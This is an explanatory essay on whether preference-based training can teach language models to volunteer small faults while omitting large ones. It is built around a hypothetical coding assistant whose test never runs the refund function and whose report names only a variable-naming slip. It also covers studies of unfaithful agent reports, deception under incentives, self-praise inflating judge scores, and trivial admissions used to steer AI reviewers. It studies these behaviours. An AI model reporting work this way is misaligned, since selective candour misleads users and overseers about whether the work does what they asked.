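# Can training on approval teach a language model to admit small faults and leave large ones unmentioned, without intent to deceive?

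## Small admissions, large omissions and training on approval

Language models that write code, summaries or analyses usually include a short report on the work. Developers shape these reports partly through approval-based training, in which a grader scores outputs and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The grader can be a human rater, a model that predicts human ratings, or a language model acting as judge. A model could learn from this to mention its small mistakes, because doing so makes it look candid, and to leave out its large ones, because mentioning them would lower its score. It is an open question whether this happens and whether it would require any intent to deceive.

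In a hypothetical case, a user asks a coding assistant for a function that issues refunds through a payment service, and for a test of that function. The assistant cannot reach the payment service from its workspace, so it writes a test that replaces the function with a stand-in and checks the stand-in's output. The test passes, but it would also pass if the function refunded the wrong customer, because the test never runs the function. The assistant reports that it has added the function, that the test passes, and that one variable name is inconsistent with the rest of the file. It does not mention that the test never runs the function.

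The variable name is a minor fault, meaning it barely affects the usefulness of the work. The test is a major fault, meaning it defeats the purpose of the work, because the user wanted the test to show whether refunds go through. The assistant flagged (mentioned unprompted) only the minor fault. Nothing it wrote is false, but the user still comes away too confident that refunds work. The remark about the variable name may well make this worse, because someone who mentions even a naming slip seems likely to have mentioned anything bigger.

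Coding agents in real use sometimes run tests that miss the relevant fault. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own). In one session, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it against a dummy client in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. In another, an agent added a filter to a list and the tests passed, even though an earlier line of code switched the filter off under one condition. Of the 435 reports they sampled and annotated, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

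That figure counts false and unsupported claims, including simple miscounts, so it doesn't measure how often the pattern in the refund example occurs. It might miss a report that contains no false sentence, and it doesn't show whether the same reports volunteered small faults. Coding agents did better in other tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes trials in which fourteen agent configurations worked on small repositories, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. These were short scripted tasks, though, and the scoring relied on counts and fixed lists of strings, which should catch a false "done" more easily than an omission.

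### Stealing thunder and the limited hangout

People also volunteer damaging facts about themselves, and one established name for this is stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) defines it as revealing negative information about oneself or one's client before someone else does. In the paper's simulated trials, damaging evidence did less harm when it was disclosed this way, apparently because the disclosure raised credibility.

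The term "limited hangout" comes from espionage. Victor Marchetti, who had spent 14 years at the CIA, described the practice in a 1978 newspaper article. When a cover story no longer holds, he wrote, intelligence professionals admit or even volunteer "some of the truth while still managing to withhold the key and damaging facts". He added that the public is usually so intrigued by the news that it "never thinks to pursue the matter further". The Eleventh Circuit quoted the passage in *Hunt v. Liberty Lobby* (1983), after E. Howard Hunt sued the newspaper's publisher for libel over the article. Marchetti's definition does not depend on the article's claims about the Kennedy assassination.

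The assistant's report in the example is closer to a limited hangout than to stealing thunder, because it admits a fault that hardly counts against the assistant and omits the damaging one. In stealing thunder, the speaker reveals the damaging fault. An assistant doing that would write, "I could not reach the payment service, so the test does not run the new function," which would serve the user well.

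Marchetti's professionals differ from the assistant in that they make admissions after a cover story has failed, whereas nobody has challenged the assistant. They also know what they are withholding and why, which has not yet been shown for a language model. A "thunder-stealing habit" is a learned tendency to volunteer minor faults and leave major ones unflagged because that pattern earned reward. The term borrows only one part of the older idea of stealing thunder, the credibility that comes from volunteering a fault. The omission of major faults resembles a limited hangout instead.

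### How approval-based training works

The most common form of approval-based training is preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between outputs. In the standard procedure, described by Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions because they have trained it on large amounts of text and then on curated answers. This model is called the reference policy, where "policy" means a model regarded as a way of choosing outputs.

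First, developers collect comparisons. The model, or several models, produce two outputs for the same prompt, and a grader marks the better one. For the refund task, one report might mention the variable name and the other might mention no fault. Comparing is easier than scoring. A grader who could not say whether a report deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say which of two reports is better. But the mark doesn't include the grader's reasons, so if the first report wins, the data do not show whether the grader liked the admission, the tone or the layout.

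Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a grader would rate an output. It assigns each output a number, $r$, and the usual statistical assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that the chance of a grader preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal numbers give a chance of one half, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its gaps match the graders' choices as closely as possible.

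Because only the difference between scores matters, adding the same amount to the score of every output for a prompt changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns which of two reports is better, but not whether either is good enough. If neither report in any pair mentions the useless test, the comparisons contain no information about that omission, and the reward model can only extrapolate when scoring a report that does mention it. Zhao makes the general point that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

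In the optimization step that follows, the model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference policy. Without it, the model can collapse onto a narrow set of outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes, and even with it, strong optimization can amplify those mistakes. Zhao gives the example of length. Raters often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications, so a reward model may come to treat length as a sign of quality, and the optimized model then pads its answers. Small admissions could work the same way, though this is an inference from the length example rather than a finding. Careful programmers mention naming slips, and a reward model might end up rewarding the mention rather than the care behind it.

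Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that the preferred output becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference policy.

None of these steps requires the model to have a view about what the user will believe. They also do not rule one out.

### Three explanations of the same report

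The assistant might have written the same words for quite different reasons.

The agent may not have noticed that its test never runs the function. If so, it isn't hiding the fault, even if it discovers it later under questioning. Coding agents do overlook such things. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent added code to set up a database and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The same errors came back after a restart. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine discarded every database command.

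The assistant may instead have learned to write reports that admit small faults and omit large ones because such reports scored well in training, much as models learn to pad their answers. This would require no intent to deceive. *Would AI Lie to You*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Bidnick Andreas as saying that if raters consistently marked certain kinds of reply as unhelpful or problematic, the model learned to avoid similar ones. In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio attributes half-truths and omissions to developers training models to imitate or please humans. Both describe a mechanism without measuring it.

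The third possibility is deceptive intent, which means producing a false belief in someone as a goal or as a means to one. Here the assistant leaves out the test because the user would otherwise reject the work, and perhaps mentions the variable name so that the user stops looking. Models misreport more when they have something to gain. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who define deception as goal-directed misrepresentation, gave nine models paired versions of the same tasks, one neutral and one with added pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict. On coding tasks, the share of runs that a judge model labelled deceptive rose for every model, and for GPT 5.6-Sol it rose from 1.6% to 31.7%. This increase is consistent with intent, but also with a habit that certain cues in the prompt set off. The judge saw only the task information and the visible outputs and actions, so the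 result does not decide between the two explanations.

These explanations can also overlap. If raters keep preferring reports that leave out major faults, training might favour a model that recognizes a bad test and stays silent. It might equally favour a model that never examines its tests closely, since that model would have no major faults to report. The second model would be unaware of the faults, but because of training on approval. This is conjecture, but it means that showing a model was unaware of a fault would not by itself rule out training on approval as the cause of the omission.

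### What the habit explanation needs

The habit explanation is a chain of four claims, each of which could fail separately. No published experiment appears to test the whole chain.

1. Graders reward small admissions. The report that mentions the variable name has to score higher, on average, than the same report without the mention. If graders treat every admitted fault as one more reason to mark the work down, the habit has no starting point.

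2. Flagging a major fault costs reward. A report that mentions both the variable name and the test has to score lower than the report that mentions only the variable name. This claim and the first have to hold for the same graders. If only the first held, training would favour admitting faults of every size; if only the second held, it would give the model no reason to volunteer the small ones. A lot depends on what the grader looks at. One who opens the test file will punish the silence, while one who reads only the report has nothing to punish. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) starts from this difficulty: a model may take a shortcut and its final output may still look correct. Yang and colleagues repeat a related suggestion from earlier work, that current rewards favour correct code and completion-oriented responses over faithful reporting, and they list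 it as a hypothesis that still needs a test.

3. Training amplifies both differences. A slight average advantage in ratings has to become a regular feature of the model's reports, despite the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Something similar has happened with self-praise. Yang and colleagues recount that in Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that simulates what software tools would return, the simulator learned to insert assurances of success that raised its judge's scores and not its accuracy. The assistant in another project, SALMON, began to append statements that its own answers were helpful or perfect. On the other side, they cite a test in which fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. All of this concerns boasting, and an admission is a different kind of signal, so the cases show that text addressed to a grader can spread through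 training without showing that small confessions do.

4. The model could have named the major fault. The fault has to be a recognized fault, one that the model can identify when someone asks about it directly; otherwise ignorance is explanation enough. The closest measurement comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They stopped coding agents at four points in each of 37 tasks and put questions to them about their own work so far, 4,799 valid questions in all. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. A reader model with only the agents' reports to go on managed 52.0%, against 92.7% for the same reader with the full record. In one run on Django, a web framework, the agent had worked out that a password change could crash the site for some users, and its progress reports did not convey the condition. So agents can often supply what their reports lack. But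 the questions came from facts already in the record, which is easier than judging unaided that a test is worthless, and most of them were not about faults of the agent's own making. In a sample that two human annotators checked, the largest share of the missing information was also not wholly absent: the reports had mentioned the matter with too little detail to answer the question. Xu and colleagues did not vary the training, so their gap could exist in a model that no grader had ever rewarded for leaving anything out.

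## Why people trust a source that volunteers a fault

The habit explanation assumes that graders reward small admissions. Since at least 1993, psychologists have studied how people respond to volunteered faults, mostly with students standing in for jurors, voters or shoppers. None of the main experiments used a source that admitted a small fault while hiding a large one, so they test only parts of the explanation. Most of them compared a source that admitted a fault with one whose fault someone else exposed. A few compared it with a source whose fault nobody mentioned, which is closer to the position of a model whose rater reads the report and never opens the files.

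### Mock trials

Williams and colleagues ran two simulated trials. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor brought it up, and in the third the defense attorney brought it up before the prosecutor repeated it. *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012) says the fact was that the man had two earlier convictions for the same crime. In the second trial, 148 students heard a civil negligence case about asbestos exposure. The damaging fact was a history of smoking, and either the witness admitted it, the opposing attorney raised it, or nobody mentioned it.

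The evidence that admitting a fault helped in these trials by increasing credibility comes from a path analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

In a master's thesis, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, Kotowski (2004) reviewed the courtroom and political experiments and found a common order in their results. Speakers persuaded best when nobody revealed the damaging fact, less well when they admitted it, and worst when someone else exposed it. A defendant would therefore do best to keep quiet about a damaging fact that nobody else will reveal.

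Admitting a fault may help because it makes a source seem more credible, an explanation Kotowski traces to experiments that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published in 1978. They gave readers reasons to expect a speaker to take a particular side. When the speaker took the other side, readers found him more honest and more persuasive. Kotowski also retells the psychologist Robert Cialdini's observation of a waiter who earned more in tips than his colleagues. The waiter would warn customers that the dish they had ordered was not particularly good and suggest a slightly cheaper one. He seemed to be giving up part of his tip for their benefit, and they responded with larger orders and larger tips. This is an observation of one waiter, not an experiment, but it illustrates the exchange that a thunder-stealing habit would depend on, in which a small visible sacrifice leaves the source more trusted overall.

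A different explanation is that people reinterpret the admitted fact. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that mock jurors saw incriminating evidence as less damaging when the person it concerned had revealed it. Williams, who also worked on the 1993 trials, told Purdue News that an admission makes the attorney and client look honest, and that jurors also infer the news can't be so bad if the attorney is willing to raise it.

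Dolnik and colleagues also tested whether an admission works only if the speaker plays the fact down. In one version, as Kotowski describes it, a defendant who had driven after drinking added that he had not drunk enough to become intoxicated. The admission also worked without this excuse. Excuses may even backfire. In a dating scenario in Kotowski's own experiment, students rated the speaker's persuasiveness at about 62 out of 100 after a plain admission and between 51 and 56 after an admission with a rebuttal.

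If people merely reinterpret the admitted fact, the assistant in the refund example gains almost nothing by mentioning the variable name, because the remark can only make a trivial fault look more trivial. The remark can make the user less worried about the test only if it raises the credibility of the whole report. Courtroom studies conflict on whether admissions do this. When Dolnik and colleagues controlled for credibility statistically, the effect of the admission did not shrink significantly, which counts against credibility as the cause. Kotowski objected that neither team had measured credibility well, since both lumped trustworthiness together with expertise. His own data weaken that objection, because the two were almost impossible to tell apart, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. His stronger objection is that an admission could work through credibility and reinterpretation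 at once, in which case controlling for only one would leave much of the effect in place.

Dolnik and colleagues found that opposing counsel could reliably stop the tactic from working by telling jurors that the other side had used it on them. People who rate model outputs normally have nobody to give them that warning.

### Careful and careless listeners

Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, varied how much attention mock jurors could give to a trial. They relied on a common distinction in persuasion research. People with the time and ability to think weigh the arguments (the central route), while people without them tend to go by cues such as whether the speaker seems honest (the peripheral route).

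Struthers and McMinn report that the experiment produced this difference by playing the trial to some participants quickly, at low volume and with many complex words, and to others louder, at a steadier pace and in simpler language. Admitting the damaging fact made a guilty verdict less likely among jurors who could process the trial only superficially, but not among those who could follow it properly. (Struthers and McMinn reverse this result in one sentence of their summary, but the original abstract is clear.) The superficial listeners judged the source more credible and then apparently treated that judgment as support for the source's arguments.

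A rater with a few minutes for a long report on unfamiliar code is in a somewhat similar position. The rater can notice the report's tone at once, but has to open a file and read it to find out whether the test runs the new function. If such a rater behaves like the superficial listeners, a candid remark will make them more likely to believe unrelated claims. A rater who does open the file should give no extra credit for the remark, and will also discover what the report left out. Careful grading would then remove the reward for both the small admissions and the large omission.

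The comparison is imperfect because Howard and colleagues made the recording hard to follow, while a hurried rater could often slow down but has no reason to. Raters in preference optimization also compare two outputs, and if the reports differ only in the remark about the variable name, the rater will focus on it. The mock trials can't show whether this would earn the remark more credit than it would get in passing or make the rater notice that only one report lists a fault.

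Some evidence about attention also conflicts with the finding of Howard and colleagues. Kotowski cites an unpublished 1995 study by Ondrus and Williams in which admission helped more when people were not mentally busy, and a 2001 report that a person's general inclination to think hard did not reliably predict the effect. Struthers and McMinn had 120 students memorize a number of either 2 or 16 digits before reading about a man with a conviction for assault. They highlight an interaction between the admission and racial stereotypes, not between the admission and memory load. The finding of Howard and colleagues is plausible, but it needs more support than one experiment on mock jurors.

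### Small flaws in good products

Some of that support comes from marketing research, which also offers the closest match to the remark about the variable name. Unlike most of the courtroom researchers, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, tested whether mentioning a minor flaw can make an otherwise good product more attractive than mentioning none. They called this the blemishing effect.

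Researchers gave people a favorable description of a product, with or without mention of a flaw that pretests had shown to be mildly negative. In the first study, they distracted some of the 141 participants by asking them to count how often they looked away from the screen. In the second, they offered chocolate bars to 235 students who were either about to take an exam or walking around campus. In the third, with 83 participants, they used a questionnaire to separate people who usually think quickly and globally from people who analyze details.

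| Product and flaw | Measure | Low effort, flaw | Low effort, no flaw | High effort, flaw | High effort, no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking boots, only two colors | Interest in buying (1–7) | 4.26 | 3.29 | 3.36 | 4.24 |
| Chocolate bar, slightly broken | Bars bought per person | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Champagne glasses, no hard box | Willingness to try (1–5) | 3.83 | 2.74 | 2.83 | 3.94 |

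People who gave the product little thought preferred it with the flaw, while those who thought about it preferred it without. This reversal between the groups was statistically clear in each study, but the six individual comparisons were not. Their t statistics were between 1.92 and 2.25, and the lowest misses the conventional two-sided threshold of a little under 2. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain.

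A fourth study, with 136 participants, changed only the position of the flaw. Everyone read a description of hiking boots and, either before or after it, saw a picture of the boots beside a damaged box. Among low-effort participants, the boots scored 2.17 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the damage came last and 1.45 when it came first. The order made no difference among high-effort participants. Ein-Gar and colleagues think that people who aren't thinking hard form an impression from the first good features, and that a weak conflicting detail makes them return to that impression and hold it more strongly. Consistent with this, the low-effort participants also rated the good features more highly when the flaw came last (7.37 against 6.58 out of 9).

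The assistant in the refund example follows the favorable order, mentioning the variable name last. No experiment here shows that reports on code work like product descriptions, but if they do, a hurried user might be more impressed by the passing test because the assistant also admitted the naming slip, even though the slip has no bearing on the test.

Admitting a fault may help a source for reasons that have nothing to do with looking honest. Ein-Gar and colleagues ran an additional study with 75 low-effort participants in three groups and found no difference in how authentic, trustworthy, credible or honest the seller seemed. A study that small could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, graders might reward a small admission without ever thinking that its author is candid.

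*From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* (Meng, Ji and Sun, 2026) examines whether trust earned by admitting one flaw carries over to something else. In the first experiment, 196 people in China used the ordering page of an invented fast-food brand. Each person saw French fries under a red banner warning of high sodium and calories, fries under a promotional banner, fries with a neutral description, or no fries. Everyone then judged a chicken salad from the same brand. Average trust in the salad, on a seven-point scale, was 5.95 after the warning, which was higher than the 5.61 after the promotion but about the same as the 5.96 after the neutral description.

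The warning did better than boasting. Compared with the neutral description, Meng and colleagues found that it raised people's rating of the brand as reliable and honest by almost half a point, but didn't measurably increase their trust in the other product, the salad, or their intention to buy it. The neutral description is the more relevant comparison for the refund report, because the question there is whether adding the naming slip improves an otherwise identical report.

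### When the fault might never come out

In the 1993 assault trial, the prosecutor had the damaging fact and used it, so the defense could only choose who would mention it first. A rater, by contrast, may never learn that the test is useless. Dolnik and colleagues found that admission worked whether or not the opposing counsel also mentioned the evidence, so the benefit doesn't depend on jurors hearing the fact twice. But it is a benefit compared with having someone else reveal the fact, and whoever wrote a bad test may avoid having it revealed at all.

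The same limit applies to the largest recent set of experiments. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) pooled six experiments in which 1,573 participants read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. Confession led to more trust than exposure by a third party, but the effect was small (a correlation of 0.13). No group read a version in which the misconduct stayed secret.

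Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also found that people who confess earn more trust when they describe how the confession came about. In their main experiment, with 201 students, trust in the politician was 3.76 out of 9 after he was exposed and 4.75 after a plain confession. It rose to 5.63 when he explained why he was coming forward and to 5.73 when he described the investigation that had uncovered the donation. Neither addition contained substantive new facts about the wrongdoing. A coding assistant could do something similar by writing that a final careful review had turned up an inconsistent variable name, which would make it look diligent without informing the user about the test.

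A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the chance of exposure. Let $S$ be the rating that work receives if a fault stays hidden, $A$ the rating if its author admits the fault, $E$ the rating if someone else exposes it, and $q$ the chance of exposure. Silence earns $(1-q)S + qE$ on average, so admission pays when

$$A > (1-q)S + qE.$$

In the courtroom, $q$ is close to 1, so the condition is roughly $A > E$, which the mock trials support. With a rater who never opens the files, $q$ is close to 0, so the condition becomes $A > S$. For a case in between, using the invented values $S = 8$, $A = 6$ and $E = 3$, admitting the fault is better than staying silent only when the chance of exposure is above 40%.

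For serious faults, most direct comparisons have found that silence works better than admission. Kotowski gave 180 students three short scenarios, including one about a bank job applicant who had lost an earlier job for stealing money. Students rated the applicant's persuasiveness at 66.73 out of 100 if the theft never came up and between 41.93 and 47.90 if he admitted it. Admission also scored lower than exposure (53.23), but that difference was not significant. The other scenarios showed almost no effects. Kotowski suspected that students had lost patience with his 25-page questionnaire, and he had to collect 33 of the 180 questionnaires again because so many answers were missing.

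Struthers and McMinn describe a 2008 study by Law in which participants found a man much more desirable if they did not learn that he had HIV. It made no significant difference whether he or someone else told them. Kotowski reports a 1996 experiment by Zablocki in which disclosure appeared to help, though the sample was too small for the differences to be significant. In that experiment, 70% of participants agreed to a date with someone who admitted to a sexually transmitted infection, compared with 60% when the subject never came up and 50% when they found out some other way.

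*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* describes a money game in which players decided whether to trust others who had earlier been generous or mean. Players who admitted to having been mean earned about as much trust as players who revealed nothing, presumably because the other players knew there was an earlier choice to reveal and took silence as bad news. A user who doesn't know that a test might not check anything would not take silence about it as bad news.

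One finding suggests that the credibility gain could be larger outside the courtroom. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite 2018 work by Krylova and others in which people seemed more credible after confessing to something that was unlikely to come out. This would apply to an assistant that admitted its test was useless, if the user realized the problem could easily have stayed hidden. The extra credibility would still have to outweigh the damage from the news itself, and in the bank scenario the gain was far too small to do that.

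The balance may be different for minor faults. If hurried readers respond to a naming slip as Ein-Gar's low-effort participants responded to a broken chocolate bar, then $A$ is above $S$ and the admission is rewarded even when nobody would have found the slip. Ein-Gar and colleagues expected severe or central flaws to lower ratings however much thought people gave the product, but they tested only minor ones.

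## How reward models and AI graders respond to admissions

A reward model or a language model acting as judge usually scores responses during training, and it may not react to a small admission the way a hurried shopper reacts to a broken chocolate bar. The habit explanation holds only if these graders reward the remark about the variable name and penalize any mention of the useless test. The clearest measurements are of how graders respond to admissions of doubt, not fault, and they are evidence against the idea that AI graders reward candor in general.

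### Doubt about the answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. For each question, they phrased a right answer and a wrong answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X," then checked which phrasing the reward model scored higher. Both phrasings give the same answer, so only the added doubt can explain a difference in score.

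A good reward model should put the four versions in this order:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five reward models tended to score wrong answers lower when they were hedged, although a hedge should raise a wrong answer's score because it warns the user. A hedge may slightly lower a right answer's score, because it makes the answer less useful, but many hedged right answers scored below unhedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy (the share of questions on which the right answer outscores the wrong one) fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

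| Reward model | How often the hedged wrong answer outscored the flat one (range over four datasets) | Fall in accuracy with a hedge on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 26.7–38.9% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3–23.9% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6–62.6% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7–10.0% | 27.1 points |

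The 62.6% comes from one dataset, PlausibleQA, which pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers. On each of the other datasets, the hedged wrong answer won less than 40% of the time.

The penalty for hedging a right answer hardly depended on whether the grader could tell that the answer was right, though being able to tell might justify marking down the hedge. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the right answer higher without a hedge than with one essentially every time, including on questions where it had ranked the right answer below a wrong one. Fein and colleagues also labeled right answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether each reward model favored the higher labels on questions it could answer itself. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35.

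Language models acting as judges have shown a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases expressing how sure the writer was, and more heavily when the phrase expressed doubt. Those judges are now old, but Fein and colleagues found the same tendency in more recent reward models.

These results rule out the simplest version of the habit explanation, in which graders reward any show of modesty, because "I'm not entirely sure" would then have raised scores. They are weaker evidence against the version in the refund example, since doubt about an answer undermines what the user asked for, while an inconsistent variable name does not. The penalty for hedging gives some support to another part of the explanation, that flagging a major fault lowers reward, because a report that admits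 its test is worthless also undermines what the user asked for.

### Remarks that leave the answer intact

An AI grader might treat a remark about a variable name as clutter. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose the better of two answers, using pairs from four preference datasets. They then added an irrelevant sentence to one of the answers, such as one saying that the answer "will go hiking this weekend". On the dataset with the largest effect, the judges picked the better answer 75% of the time without the sentence, 57% when it was in the better answer and 84% when it was in the worse one. On the other three datasets, adding the sentence to the better answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points.

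A naming slip is at least relevant to the code, so mentioning it should do less harm than a remark about hiking. Still, the result is the opposite of the blemishing effect in the product experiments.

Wang and colleagues also found tentative evidence in the other direction. The reasoning models among their judges, which write out a chain of thought before answering, tended to choose whichever answer came second. Wang and colleagues suspected that these judges were reading the first answer as a step in an argument and the second as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the preference for the second answer grew. They call this superficial reflection bias, and they also found it in DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

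The paper shows the size of the increase only in a chart, but it gives figures for the preference that the phrase strengthened, which was for the second answer. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer 85% of the time when it came second and 60% when it came first. On the other three datasets, the gap was between 3 and 11 percentage points.

The experiment shows that words resembling second thoughts can change a judge's choice even when the answers stay the same. It does not show that confessing a fault raises a score, because the inserted phrase was not part of either answer and admitted nothing. A coding report might contain words that resemble second thoughts, such as "On a final pass I noticed that one variable name is inconsistent," but these would be part of the output being judged, and nobody has shown that they help there.

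### Stated limitations in AI peer review

Academic papers are a closer parallel to the refund report, because authors describe their own work and choose which of its faults to mention. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, collected 2,700 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The average paper stated 6 or 7 limitations, and the discussions with reviewers added 10 to 12 more. Al Azher and colleagues write that many authors disclose only partial or trivial limitations, partly because they fear that admitting major ones would get the paper rejected. The counts can't confirm this claim, because they don't separate severe limitations from trivial ones.

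AI reviewers seem to rely heavily on what authors disclose. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared the limitations stated in 500 papers with the points reviewers raised. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with the stated limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. Three other language models of the time also repeated the stated limitations more than human reviewers did.

One of the papers proposed a training method that adds noise. It conceded that it relied on one main evaluation, barely tested larger models, mostly used fixed settings and could not fully explain why the method worked. The AI review listed the same four weaknesses.

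Ye and colleagues argue that authors could disclose trivial or easily repaired faults to crowd out more serious criticism and tilt an AI reviewer toward acceptance. Small admissions would earn reward even if they did not lead the grader to rate the author as more credible, because the grader would only have to list the disclosed weaknesses and stop looking for others. The public responds in much the same way in Marchetti's account of the limited hangout.

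The 4.5-fold difference does not show that this happens, because it is a difference in overlap, not in scores, and Ye and colleagues did not add limitations to any paper or remove them. Human reviewers may also skip a limitation because the authors have already conceded it, which would produce low overlap even if the reviewers did not scrutinize the paper more deeply. The weaknesses in the noise example are also not trivial.

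Nobody appears to have repeated the overlap measurement with newer models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) is a small study but more useful for the question of reward. Guo deleted the stated limitations from 21 papers and had GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 review them and estimate where each ranked among all submissions. Compared with deleting background text, deleting the limitations raised the estimated rank of two papers by three or more percentile points and lowered that of four.

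If stating limitations had hurt the papers, they should have risen once the limitations were deleted. More fell than rose, which suggests that stating limitations helped slightly, but with six papers, chance alone would produce at least four falls about a third of the time. The deletions also covered whatever limitations the authors had chosen to state, so a benefit from stating trivial ones could have canceled out a penalty for stating serious ones.

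Another of Guo's experiments suggests that admitting a fault could hurt a paper's rating if the reviewer copies the admission into the review. Guo removed the scores from reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 and asked models to rate the papers from the remaining criticism alone. The share of papers rated on the accept side was 35 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5's criticism. When Guo had the reviews rewritten to keep each technical point but drop evaluative wording, a gap of 24 points remained. The rewritten reviews by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. The lists also differed in content, so the extra items may not explain the gap. But if longer lists do lower scores, an author who volunteers a trivial fault risks a lower score by giving the reviewer another weakness to list.

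Rewriting a paper can raise its AI review scores. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a language model revise papers over ten rounds in response to AI reviews. They report higher overall scores for 36% of 984 papers. Their settings ranged from cosmetic edits to fabricated results, but none isolated the effect of stating a limitation.

### When the grader misses the major fault

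The reward for staying silent about a major fault depends on whether the grader finds it anyway. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that automatic reviewers failed to notice when researchers altered papers so that their reasoning no longer held. Some of the alterations were debatable, and human annotators often disagreed about edits to a paper's conclusions or findings, for example when the edit only inserted the word "significant". Failing to object to such an edit is less serious than failing to notice a test that never runs the code it is supposed to check.

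AI graders have also been lenient with weak work. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 papers. They found that the model inflated the ratings of papers that people had rated low, but agreed more closely with people on stronger papers. If weak papers contain more major faults, this grader was most lenient where those faults were most common.

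AI graders may no longer be that lenient. In Guo's main sample, Claude Opus 5.5 put 12% of papers on the accept side, while 31% of the human reviews fell on that side. The OpenAI models never went above 29%. But harsh graders can still fail to tell good work from bad. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra placed award-winning papers at almost the same median percentile as ordinary submissions. Guo also tested whether the models rated papers that a conference had accepted higher than those it had rejected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.49, GPT-6 Astra 0.51 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.84.

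All of this concerns research papers. A useless test is probably easier to spot than a flawed argument, if the grader opens the file. But when a grader cannot tell sound work from unsound work, a model loses almost no reward by leaving out a major fault. The two GPT models did better, at 0.66 and 0.72, when Guo used their percentile estimates instead of their ratings on a four-point scale. A coarse scale can hide differences that the grader has partly detected, including any small effect of an admission.

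### Points for stating a limitation

Some graders follow a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Even an unbiased grader could reward small admissions if the rubric includes a point for stating a limitation.

Suppose a rubric for the refund task gives 4 points for the function, 3 for a test that checks it, 2 for clear writing and 1 for stating a limitation (the numbers are invented). A grader who reads only the report gives 9 points to a version that admits nothing and 10 to a version that mentions the variable name. A version that also mentions the useless test gets 7, because it loses the 3 points for the test and earns nothing more for candor. The grader has applied every criterion as written, and the scores fall in the order that the habit explanation depends on.

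The trivial fault earns the point here because the criterion requires only that the report state a limitation. Other rubrics account for importance. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) uses a five-point scale on which critical issues that substantially affect a paper's findings score 5 and limitations with little bearing on them score 2. If that scale replaced the single point in the refund rubric, and the grader scored the most important fault mentioned, the naming slip would earn 2 points and the useless test 5, and both reports would total 11.

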